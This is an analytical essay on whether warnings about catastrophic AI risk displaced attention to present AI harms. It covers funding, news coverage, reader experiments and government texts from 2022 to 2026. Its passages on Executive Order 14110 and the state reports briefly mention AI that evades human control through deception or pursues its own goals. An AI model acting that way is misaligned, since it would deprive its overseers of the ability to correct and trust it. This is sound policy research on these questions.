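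The accusation fits Anthropic better, because it warns of catastrophe and might benefit from rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet. It has given at least $40 million, about four times the original AI Safety Fund, to Public First Action, a nonprofit linked to the super PACs. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, so this sum shouldn't be added to the $63 million. But Public First Action opposes federal pre-emption, in which Congress would stop states from regulating AI. Pre-emption could override state laws on present harms as well as laws like New York's. Public First also helped elect Manny Rutinel, who co-wrote Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by automated systems. In these cases, money from people worried about catastrophe helped to protect rules that AI ethics groups want.

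OpenAI's record is more mixed. Its executives called for federal safety rules in 2026 while Leading the Future spent Brockman's money on candidates who opposed restrictions. OpenAI says Brockman donated in a personal capacity. Leading the Future says it wants a national framework for regulating AI, and its nonprofit arm has run advertisements asking Congress for one standard in place of state rules. AI companies have tried and failed to get Congress to ban state regulation, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*.

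The accusation could still prove right if federal law pre-empts state law. If Congress passed a law that dealt only with catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and also overrode state laws on biased hiring software, companies would have used concern about distant dangers to escape rules on present ones. That would be true even if nobody in AI safety had asked for that trade and ethics groups' budgets had gone up.

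## Media and public attention

Critics in 2023 complained more often about lost attention than about lost money. Researchers have tested in experiments whether warnings of extinction make people worry less about present harms. It is harder to tell whether the warnings crowded those harms out of the news, because the evidence is mainly article counts, which can't show what reporters would otherwise have written.

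### News coverage before and after ChatGPT

Newspapers were discussing the dangers of AI long before ChatGPT. Fast and Horvitz's study of 30 years of AI coverage in the New York Times, described in *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), found growing concern about losing control of AI alongside hopes for benefits in areas such as health care. But articles from before chatbots dealt far more with productivity and efficiency than with ethics or regulation, according to research summarized in *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026). A review of 30 studies, cited in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, also found mostly positive coverage with an economic slant.

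The media still gave present harms plenty of coverage. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) describes a study by Dennis Nguyen in which 47% of articles about AI explicitly mentioned risks such as cybercrime, false information, surveillance or biased data. These mentions declined in 2020 and 2021, more than a year before the extinction statement, so coverage of present harms can fall for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

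ChatGPT's release in November 2022 greatly increased media coverage of AI. In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) found that a group of online publications went from an average of 132 AI articles a month to 842. Each article also mentioned AI about a third more times, so AI was probably the main subject more often.

After such growth, a topic could lose most of its share of coverage while the number of articles about it barely fell. Suppose 20% of the earlier articles, or about 26 a month, had been about bias. If that share had fallen to 3% after ChatGPT's release, there would still have been 25 a month. Warnings of extinction would have had to crowd out present harms almost completely to reduce the number of articles about those harms, though they could more easily have slowed the growth in that number.

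### Extinction and present harms in the same news

The broadest count of AI risks in the news is *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). It covers English-language articles from news sites in 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024, a period that includes the open letter and the extinction statement. Allaham and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. The article counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

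| Subject | Share of articles | Articles |
|---|---|---|
| Effects on society | 50.6% | 8,250 |
| – the economy, including jobs | 25.3% | 4,130 |
| – deception and manipulation | 18.5% | 3,020 |
| Law and rights | 32.9% | 5,370 |
| – privacy | 13.6% | 2,220 |
| – discrimination and bias | 13.0% | 2,120 |
| Effects on the mind, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% | 2,320 |
| Harmful content | 8.3% | 1,350 |
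| Existential risk, including loss of control | 7.2% | 1,180 |
| Environment | 1.9% | 300 |

Articles about economic harm outnumbered those about existential risk by 3.5 to 1, and privacy and discrimination each had nearly twice as many articles as existential risk. The main categories add up to 115%, so some articles covered more than one kind of harm.

By these figures, even if every article about existential risk had replaced one about another harm, the other harms would have lost about 7% of their coverage. But an average over nearly three years could hide a much larger loss in June 2023, and counting articles gives a front-page story the same weight as a short item near the back.

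The sorting was also imperfect. GPT-4o scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human coders, though the researchers checked 1,060 of its decisions by hand and judged only about 15% plainly wrong. They failed to download nearly three-quarters of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls, so the newspapers that ministers and donors read may be under-represented. However, *Disappointment or hype?*, a content analysis of three prominent American dailies, found that these newspapers also emphasised AI's current effects over speculative futures.

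*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, covers 12,385 articles from six countries. It shares its period and much of its method with their other study, so it isn't independent confirmation, but it shows how category names can mislead. In the United States, 20.2% of articles covered discrimination and toxic content, and 20.0% covered the safety, failures and limits of AI systems. The second category includes ordinary chatbot faults, so the similar figures don't mean that AI ethics and AI safety received equal coverage. Left-leaning outlets wrote about how easily users could get round ChatGPT's safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote about the end of humanity.

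"Discrimination" is just as ambiguous. Right-leaning outlets covered it in 36.1% of their articles and left-leaning ones in 24.9%. The left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour and on the wrongful arrest of a pregnant woman after a face-recognition error. The right-leaning outlets complained, for example, that Google's Gemini showed America's founding fathers as people of colour and that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. An increase in stories about biased AI may therefore have little to do with the harms that AI ethics researchers study.

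Bruinsma and colleagues searched Swedish newspaper opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023 and sorted by hand the 74 pieces that were really about AI. Of these, 31 focused mainly on concrete, short-term risks, 11 on hypothetical or existential risks, and 32 on something other than risk. Both kinds of risk article became more common from January 2023, and those on short-term risks increased more. This is consistent with an expanding pool of attention, but a general surge of interest in AI would have produced the same pattern. The sample is also small, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11 pieces on hypothetical or existential risks. One of the researchers had co-written an article in February 2023 whose Swedish title means "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems", so the complaint about distraction predates the open letter. Another member of the team coded that article.

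Neither field should be credited with all the negative coverage of AI, because North American news organisations may simply report on AI as they report on everything else. Piper and Pearman compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects, from 12 news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. North American articles about AI had a 33% chance of being negative, compared with 13% to 15% for AI articles from the other regions and 41% for North American articles on other subjects. North American AI stories were also more likely than those from the other regions to have a cautionary moral, by 15 percentage points, but the gap shrank to 5 points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for the articles' general tone.

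### Experiments on readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested how articles affect readers, which article counts can't show. Its three online experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, each with a few opening lines. Another read about AI's present harms, a third about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in subject but not in style.

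People then rated both kinds of risk. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause each harm or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed up probability and seriousness, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The third experiment used all three questions.

The table shows how the headlines about catastrophe changed people's ratings. The adjusted p-value accounts for the number of hypotheses tested, and a value below 0.05 is conventionally considered statistically significant.

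| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Present harms are likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Present harms would be significant | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
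| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. Six of the seven estimates for present harms were also increases, though only one was significant. The seventh, from the second experiment, was a fall of 0.42, which is what the critics would expect, and it narrowly missed significance. But the third experiment, which was larger and partly meant to check the first two, found a small increase. Its unadjusted p-values imply that neither the likelihood nor the significance of present harms is likely to have fallen by more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales.

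People were also more worried about present harms than existential ones to begin with, and reading about extinction didn't reverse that order. In the third experiment, they thought AI was more capable of causing present harms and more likely to do so, but they rated the consequences of both as about equally serious.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about present harms. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. A LessWrong post, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, went further, taking the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

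That is more than the experiments can show. A participant could give both dangers a nine out of ten, but editors, funders and legislators often have to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi asked people in the first two experiments to rank outcomes, which is closer to a real choice, but their published test of distraction uses only the ratings. Participants also read five headlines once, and months of coverage might have a different effect. By February 2024, many people in the control group had probably already heard the warnings, which would make any effect harder to detect.

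### The finite pool of worry

Hoes and Gilardi tested what psychologists call the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, the idea that people have a limited capacity for worry, so concern about a new danger reduces concern about older ones. Elke Weber, who studies how people judge environmental risks, applied the idea to climate change.

The Covid-19 pandemic was a severe test of the hypothesis, and British surveys from 2019 and 2020 gave it little support. Concern about climate change held up even though people had a much more urgent danger to think about. News coverage of climate change, however, dropped sharply in spring 2020, so a subject can evidently lose space in the news while people stay just as worried about it.

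Recent polling also suggests that alarm about catastrophe can coexist with broader unease about AI. Kommersant's *«Ажиотаж вокруг ИИ напоминает финансовый пузырь»*, a digest of the foreign press from autumn 2026, quotes a New York Times article about a Reuters/Ipsos poll. Nearly three-quarters of respondents said AI companies should do more to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and the share who thought AI was bad for society had risen slightly in a month. The poll results don't show whether worry about bias or privacy in particular rose or fell. Measuring that would require repeated survey questions about each danger.

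Worry doesn't necessarily lead to action either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people. According to *From catastrophic to concrete*, a summary by the Centre for Future Generations, one of the organisations behind the paper, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group.

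Trippenbach and colleagues recommend campaigning on everyday concerns to get the public to demand regulation. If AI safety groups took this advice, they would pay to publicise some of the harms that AI ethics groups work on. That could benefit AI ethics groups, but it could also create the kind of rivalry for supporters that Zhu described.

### Searches and followers

What people search for online may differ from what they tell pollsters. In late 2023, a writer used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate whether interest in extinction drew searches away from other subjects. The writer works in AI governance and is closer to AI safety than to AI ethics.

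General interest in AI makes this difficult, because people searched more often for everything to do with AI after ChatGPT came out. The writer therefore assumes that general interest in AI affects searches for both extinction and ethics, and that interest in extinction may also affect searches for ethics. The model holds general interest constant and treats the remaining connection between the two as cause and effect. This works only if nothing else influences both.

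The table gives some of the estimates, all in standard deviations, which measure how much searches for a subject usually vary. The first column of figures shows the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in interest in extinction. The last column shows how searches actually changed between the months after ChatGPT's release and the period after the warnings of spring 2023.

| Search subject | Estimated effect | 95% range | Actual change |
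|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 | −0.44 to −0.10 | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | −0.24 to −0.02 | +1.0 |
| AI Now Institute | 0.0 | −0.13 to +0.29 | +0.9 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 | −0.03 to +0.39 | +0.5 |
| Timnit Gebru | +0.2 | −0.04 to +0.37 | +0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.06 to +0.49 | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender, a linguist and AI critic | +0.4 | +0.20 to +0.59 | −0.1 |

For ten of the model's 14 subjects, the effect can't be distinguished from zero. Among the other four, interest in extinction seems to have raised searches for Bender and the league and lowered searches for copyright and AI ethics. The writer mentions only copyright as a possible case of distraction, but the range for AI ethics is also entirely below zero. The copyright result is less informative, since most people who look up copyright have no interest in AI.

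As in the earlier example about money, the actual change and the estimated effect can go in opposite directions. Searches for copyright rose by 1.3 standard deviations despite a negative estimate, and searches for Bender fell slightly despite a positive one.

Other events could easily have affected searches for both extinction and ethics. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he put the danger of advanced AI in the news and revived discussion of Gebru's departure from the same company. The model would attribute some of the resulting searches for Gebru to interest in extinction. Attention to ethics could also have increased searches for extinction, if people read an ethics researcher's attack on the extinction statement and then looked up the statement.

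The model doesn't perform very well on an easier test. Interest in extinction ought to raise searches for Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued in TIME that spring for shutting down AI development. The estimate is +0.1 for him, which is lower than the estimate for Gebru, and −0.1 for the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. If the model barely detects these connections, it could also miss a modest amount of displacement.

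The same writer found that well-known people in AI ethics gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the coverage of extinction risk as before it. Meredith Whittaker, Bender and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-writes the newsletter AI Snake Oil, each had a sudden jump in followers around that time or just afterwards. The dispute itself may have helped, since critics of the warnings had something topical to say. But some new followers may have been interested only in the dispute, and not in subjects such as welfare algorithms.

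### Editors have to choose

Critics could accept everything Hoes and Gilardi found and still be right that AI safety and AI ethics compete for news coverage, because space in the news is limited even if people's capacity for worry isn't. An evening newscast, for example, has only one lead story.

Extinction took the lead in media coverage in September 2026. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, reported that AI was the top story on all three American networks in the middle of the month. Writing for a conservative media-watchdog website, he accused ABC and NBC of spreading hysteria. Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, also complained that the press had spent weeks telling people that software was about to kill everyone, when the rushed adoption of AI already had plenty of potentially fatal consequences.

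No one seems to have published a count of that summer's coverage by type of risk, so it isn't clear which stories the warnings replaced. On the evening news, they probably replaced stories about politics, war or the weather, because national newscasts rarely lead with biased software. The warnings also prompted articles about other AI harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, used them to draw attention to data centres and AI weapons.

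Coverage from 2026 is also harder to divide between the two fields than coverage from 2023. A German commentator quoted in Kommersant's *«Огромные команды с гигантскими бюджетами работают над уничтожением человечества»* wrote that six months earlier he would probably have dismissed the warnings as publicity. He changed his mind after swarms of AI agents carried out illegal hacking attacks. A report on such an attack describes both harm that has already happened and a loss of control over AI, so it could count towards either field.

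One article can cover both kinds of danger in the space of one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a reply to Nature's editorial, accepts that time and money are finite but argues that this is a reason to consider short-term and long-term risks together. Some reporters already do, judging by the overlapping categories in the 27-country count.

An editor who wanted only one AI story a day, and who ran the extinction statement on 31 May 2023, would have held back a story about face recognition, no matter how worried readers were about the technology. If the story ran the next day, the delay mattered little. If it never ran, the published archive would contain no trace of it, and a researcher would need the newsroom's records of stories reporters had proposed.

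## Catastrophic risk and rights in government texts

A government text can cover more topics than an evening newscast. An official can add a paragraph on biological weapons to an executive order without deleting the one on biased hiring software. The limits are tighter later, when agencies have to assign staff, meet deadlines and investigate companies. AI safety and AI ethics could therefore appear in the same law without conflict and still compete over its enforcement.

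### How to measure attention in a text

The simplest measure is a count of passages. A researcher divides a text into sentences or numbered paragraphs and assigns each one to safety, ethics, both or neither, according to the harm it deals with. As with grants, the word "safe" isn't enough to put a passage under safety. A paragraph on pathogens designed with AI goes to safety, and one on biased bail decisions goes to ethics.

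A count of binding duties is stricter because it includes only sentences that require a particular body to do something, usually with the word "shall". It would include an instruction to the labour secretary to publish guidance within 180 days, but not a promise that the government will promote fairness. It also matters whether the duty falls on a company or a government agency.

The last step is to check when each duty takes effect, who can punish a breach, and whether anyone has money to carry out the duty.

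*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scored 91 policies on five subjects, including civil and human rights, safety and security, and national security, then tested the method on 883 documents from AGORA, a database of AI laws and standards. A program compares 200-word chunks of each text with descriptions of the subjects. It detects whether a text discusses a subject, not what the text does about it, so a clause exempting companies from a civil-rights rule could score as highly as the rule itself.

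Automatic scoring can also create false evidence of displacement. Carvão and colleagues gave the same scoring task to six commercial language models, and some of them gave each law almost no credit for anything but its main subject. For the AI section of an American defence bill, DeepSeek's model gave national security 38.75 points out of 100 and civil and human rights zero. Anyone using that model to track laws over time might conclude that security had replaced rights, because the model tends not to credit one law with both.

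The researchers' own program has the opposite weakness. It gave the same section at least 49 points on all five subjects, including antitrust. Most of its scores fall between 40 and 65, so a real loss of rights language could easily go unnoticed.

### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. If warnings about extinction had pushed present harms off the government's agenda, the order would likely have neglected them.

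| Measure | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles, out of eight | 1 | 4 |
| Length of those principles | About 23 lines | About 85 lines |
| Duties on agencies, out of 150 | 23 | Civil rights was the second-largest single topic |
| Duties with a deadline | 90% in the safety section | 64% for civil rights, 50% for workers, 50% for privacy |
| New money in the order | None | None |

*Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023) devotes more of its principles to ethics than to safety. Four cover workers, civil rights, consumers and privacy, while only one is mainly about safety and security. The other three cover innovation, the government's own use of AI, and relations with other countries. But the order also includes catastrophic risk in its definitions, identifying a class of powerful models partly by whether they could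 help non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, or could evade human control through deception.

The two fields are closer when measured by number of requirements. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023) found 150 requirements, of which 23 were about safety standards, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, or chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 21 were about recruiting AI specialists for the government. Axios (2024), using the same tracker, ranked recruitment first, followed by equity and civil rights, consumer protection and immigration.

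Safety is missing from that ranking because the tracker splits it into several topics. Together, those topics rank above recruitment. A fair comparison would combine civil rights, consumer protection, privacy and workers in the same way, and that total could well exceed 23.

The order gave most of the duties to government agencies, but its main direct requirement for companies was about safety. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government about their training runs and safety test results.

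Safety tasks also had firmer deadlines. According to Stanford HAI, agencies had completed, or at least the public could verify that they had completed, a considerably higher share of the tasks with deadlines in earlier AI orders than of those without. Public Citizen's *EO on AI*, a separate list of the order's tasks, begins with a 270-day deadline for work on industry standards. In January 2024, White House officials told Axios that agencies had finished everything due in the first 90 days.

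Neither field got new money from the order, because only Congress can provide it. Agencies had hired more than 150 AI specialists by April 2024, but existing staff took on the order's tasks on top of their usual work. "We didn't take things off their plate," Ben Buchanan, a White House official, told Axios. Staff time was scarce, so an office with duties in both fields would probably have done the ones with deadlines first. Safety work could therefore have delayed ethics work, even though the order gave ethics more space.

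Nobody seems to have measured whether that happened. Joy Buolamwini, who had complained that month about a shift in legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive". Other critics who worked on present harms said it would be hard to enforce or that it dealt too little with how companies build AI.

The order lasted less than 15 months. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to a note in the US Code reproduced by CounselStack. By then, nearly all of the order's deadlines for agencies had passed. The revocation therefore mainly affected continuing duties, which were more common in the sections on civil rights and privacy, but it also ended the requirement that companies report their safety tests.

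### From the Blueprint to Bletchley

Before 2023, government texts on AI often discussed rights but rarely catastrophic risk. Campos and Schiff write that AI ethics was unusually successful in getting policymakers' attention, and that government strategies routinely had long sections on it.

The five principles in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, cover safe and effective systems, discrimination, privacy, explanations of automated decisions, and the right to deal with a person instead. A keyword search would count the first principle as AI safety, but the examples given for it are ordinary product failures, such as hospital software that predicts sepsis poorly. The Blueprint doesn't deal with catastrophe and imposes no duties.

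The US standards agency NIST published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, two months before the open letter calling for a pause. The framework lists seven qualities of trustworthy AI, including privacy, fairness and accountability. It also advises developers to stop work on a system that presents catastrophic risks until they can manage them. Congress had asked for the framework in a law passed in 2020, so the publicity of spring 2023 did not prompt its brief mention of catastrophe.

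Rights language can also weaken for reasons unrelated to AI safety. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes legal scholar Margot Kaminski's argument that rules for managing a technology's risks in advance assume people will adopt it anyway, and may miss harms that are hard to quantify or fall on marginalised groups. If Kaminski is right, a rule that requires companies to manage the risk of discrimination may protect people less than a right not to suffer it, even if the two are counted equally in a tally of passages.

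The Bletchley Declaration gave catastrophic risk its most prominent place in a government text. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed it at the British summit on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his order. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It also listed human rights, fairness, privacy and the reduction of bias among the issues governments had to address. It set no binding duties on catastrophic risk or rights.

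The summit's agenda is better evidence of displacement than its declaration, because a meeting has a limited number of sessions. Three of the four discussions of risk were about misuse, unexpected advances and loss of control, and the fourth covered social effects, including those on democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said they didn't mean to play down present harms, but thought existing international bodies and national governments could deal with them better.

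That explanation is reasonable for a first meeting on a new subject. Ethics researchers didn't lose places they already had, since Britain called the summit to discuss the most advanced models. But ministers had only two days, and they spent most of the time set aside for risk on one field.

### Europe

The EU's AI Act is the best evidence that the pool can expand, because its drafting began before the warnings about catastrophic risk and ended after them. The European Commission's 2021 proposal banned some uses of AI and regulated "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses asylum claims. It had no separate rules for the most powerful general-purpose models.

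In June 2023, the European Parliament proposed rules for such models and a requirement that some users of high-risk systems assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using them. The law that took effect in August 2024 includes altered versions of both. Developers of the most powerful models have to test them, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Legislators thus added duties for both kinds of harm in 2023, the year when extinction was most in the news.

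The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The convention covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and contains almost nothing about catastrophe. Britain, the EU and the United States signed it on the first day. It binds only countries that ratify it, needs five ratifications to take effect, and lets governments exempt activities that protect national security. Still, governments finished a rights treaty within ten months of the Bletchley summit.

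The two fields fared differently in Europe in 2026. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that a new law had postponed the main high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first date is 16 months later than the original one in August 2026. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect in August 2026 as planned.

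The high-risk rules are still in the law, so a count of passages would barely show this change. But the enforcement dates show that people harmed by biased hiring software lost more than a year of protection, while the AI safety rules were not delayed.

Even so, it is a poor example of displacement. The law's main purpose was to make compliance easier for business, and companies would have had the same reasons to ask for a delay even if nobody had worried about extinction. The same law also bans AI systems for making intimate images of people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse, from December 2026. The rules on general-purpose models also require developers to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, so the enforcement that began in August is not all about AI safety.

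### Washington after January 2025

The federal government moved in the opposite direction. Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days after revoking Biden's order, called for American dominance in AI and for systems free of "ideological bias" (Federal Register, 2025). It directed officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to write an action plan. It did not address catastrophic risk or civil rights.

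In February 2025, governments met again, this time in Paris. Their statement, which the United States and Britain didn't sign, called for AI that was open, inclusive, ethical and sustainable, and discussed jobs and energy use. It barely mentioned catastrophic risk, the main subject at Bletchley.

Language about AI safety shrank at the Paris summit while language about AI ethics largely remained, the clearest such split between the two fields in this period. However, the French hosts mainly wanted to encourage investment in AI and its use, so economic growth may have displaced safety more than ethics did.

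America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, brought back part of the AI safety agenda. It recommended that the government test advanced models for national-security risks, screen orders for synthetic DNA, and pay for research on how to interpret and control AI systems. It also recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's risk framework. It included proposals on job training and fake evidence in court, but none on discrimination by automated systems.

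| Text | Catastrophic risk | Rights and other present harms | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, 2022 | Absent | Main subject | None |
| NIST framework, January 2023 | Brief mention | Several of its seven qualities | Voluntary |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | One principle, 23 duties | Four principles, many duties | Binding, mostly on agencies |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Main subject | List of concerns | None |
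| EU AI Act, 2024 | Duties for the most powerful models | Bans and high-risk duties | Binding, in stages |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Almost absent | Main subject | Binding if ratified |
| Executive Order 14179, January 2025 | Absent | Absent | Binding on agencies |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Almost absent | A main subject | None |
| America's AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, research on control | Jobs and deepfakes, but not discrimination | Recommendations |

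Rights language didn't shrink when catastrophic risk entered these texts in 2023. Biden's order turned some of the Blueprint's principles into duties for agencies, and its section on civil rights cites the Blueprint. Still, the order might have contained more on rights if nobody had mentioned extinction.

The government then dropped both kinds of language in January 2025, when a new president took office. By July, its Action Plan included work on weapons but omitted discrimination. The administration left discrimination out because it objected to the Blueprint's aims in their own right, as its earlier cuts to research on diversity had shown, and not in exchange for the work on weapons. AI safety did better when officials could present it as national security, which fits research on biological weapons but not research on biased mortgage software.

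States have filled part of the gap. In 2026, California adopted laws on auditing AI and on employers who let AI alone decide to fire someone. Protecting workers from such firings is clearly AI ethics, while auditing could serve either field. American law therefore still includes rights language, but a worker's protection now depends much more on where they live.

### State reports, hearings and bills

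Published studies of larger collections of texts also suggest that catastrophic risk took up little of legislators' attention. Migineishvili and colleagues read reports by official AI committees in 18 American states, most of them published in 2024 or later. They compared the risks in those reports with a database of 65 research documents that classify AI risks.

| Risk | State reports | Research documents |
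|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 61% | 70% |
| Misinformation | 44% | 46% |
| Over-reliance and similar problems | 27% | 32% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 13% | 57% |
| AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human values | 0% | 48% |

At most two or three of the 18 reports mentioned weapons or mass harm, and none discussed AI pursuing its own goals. After a year of warnings about such risks, the committees barely covered them, so the warnings can't have displaced much else in their reports. The committees gave far more attention to AI's benefits. Migineishvili and colleagues scored each report from 0 to 2 for how thoroughly it covered the benefits and risks of AI in each sector. For government services, the 18 reports scored 30 out of a possible 36 on benefits and 21 on risks. For agriculture, they mentioned no risks.

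The states may be a special case, because committees formed to study schools, public services and local jobs have little reason to discuss nuclear weapons, which they would expect the federal government to handle. A member of Congress is more likely to have to choose between catastrophic risk and rights.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed about 15 hours of testimony from six hearings on AI that a Senate judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The three witnesses at the second hearing, in July 2023, were Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, all well known for warning about catastrophe. But the fourth hearing was about journalism and the fifth about election deepfakes, and the witnesses at the sixth included Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru.

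Leach found that industry witnesses put forward three ideas, which senators often adopted: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and America must lead. She argues that these ideas made present harms seem worth tolerating. She counts ten industry witnesses among 16 participants, but elsewhere writes that 21 people testified. If she is right, optimism did more than fear of extinction to push present harms aside, and it also weakened the case for drastic safety measures. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, thought superhuman AI might be only a few years away but said he didn't expect a pause in development.

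Her method can't show how much time each kind of harm received, because she grouped statements by theme without counting them and chose examples that illustrate the industry's influence. Someone could use the same transcripts to count the minutes spent on weapons, bias and jobs.

The bills introduced in Congress are consistent with the hearings. Between June and November 2023, members of both parties introduced bills on companies' liability for AI content, privacy technology, workers' rights, deepfakes and election interference. These bills suggest that Congress was not focused only on extinction, though introducing a bill takes much less effort than passing one.

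Larger collections exist, but they were built for other purposes. Carvão and colleagues describe a study by Ha of 204 AI bills introduced in Congress from 2021 to 2024, which identified the bills' topics and tone from short summaries. A second study, by researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, covers 1,804 state and federal bills from 2023 to April 2025 and traces how legislators copy language from one another. According to Carvão and colleagues, civil rights, safety and security are prominent in that study. To test for displacement, researchers would have to code the bills in these collections by month and harm, then compare those from before and after the warnings.

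### The fellows in Washington

The strongest evidence that money got AI safety onto the agenda concerns staffing rather than government texts. In the October 2023 Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Bordelon reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group.

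Horizon fellows were unusually well placed. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Blumenthal, who was proposing that the government license developers of advanced AI, had a fellow who had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and the defence and state departments. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that fellows would help draft legislation and educate members of Congress.

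The network also included experts who advised Congress from outside. Open Philanthropy gave the think tank RAND $15.5 million in April and May 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. In April, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a detailed licensing proposal, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He later testified to a Senate panel about catastrophic risks. Senator Mitt Romney said such testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

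Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a co-author of the Blueprint, gave Bordelon the clearest argument for a fixed pool. He said Congress has such a short attention span for technology that "we get one shot" before it moves on. If he is right, a fellow who persuades a senator to use that chance for licensing takes it away from a law on discrimination. Deborah Raji expected the focus on extinction to produce unsuitable policies, and thought licensing would entrench the biggest companies.

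Tim Stretton of the watchdog group POGO called the arrangement a conflict of interest because of Open Philanthropy's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. Lazzaro (2023), writing in Fortune a few days later, described the influence as covert.

The people involved disputed much of this. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its policy grantees didn't share its concern about catastrophe. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the programme pursued no particular policy and didn't screen applicants for their views on long-term risk. But Bordelon found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that said the programme would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks. The document also said it valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview.

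The congressional offices said that senators made their own decisions and that senior staff supervised the fellows. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. A Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and science funding. RAND said its donors couldn't influence its findings, and that analysts could study catastrophic risk and other effects of AI at the same time.

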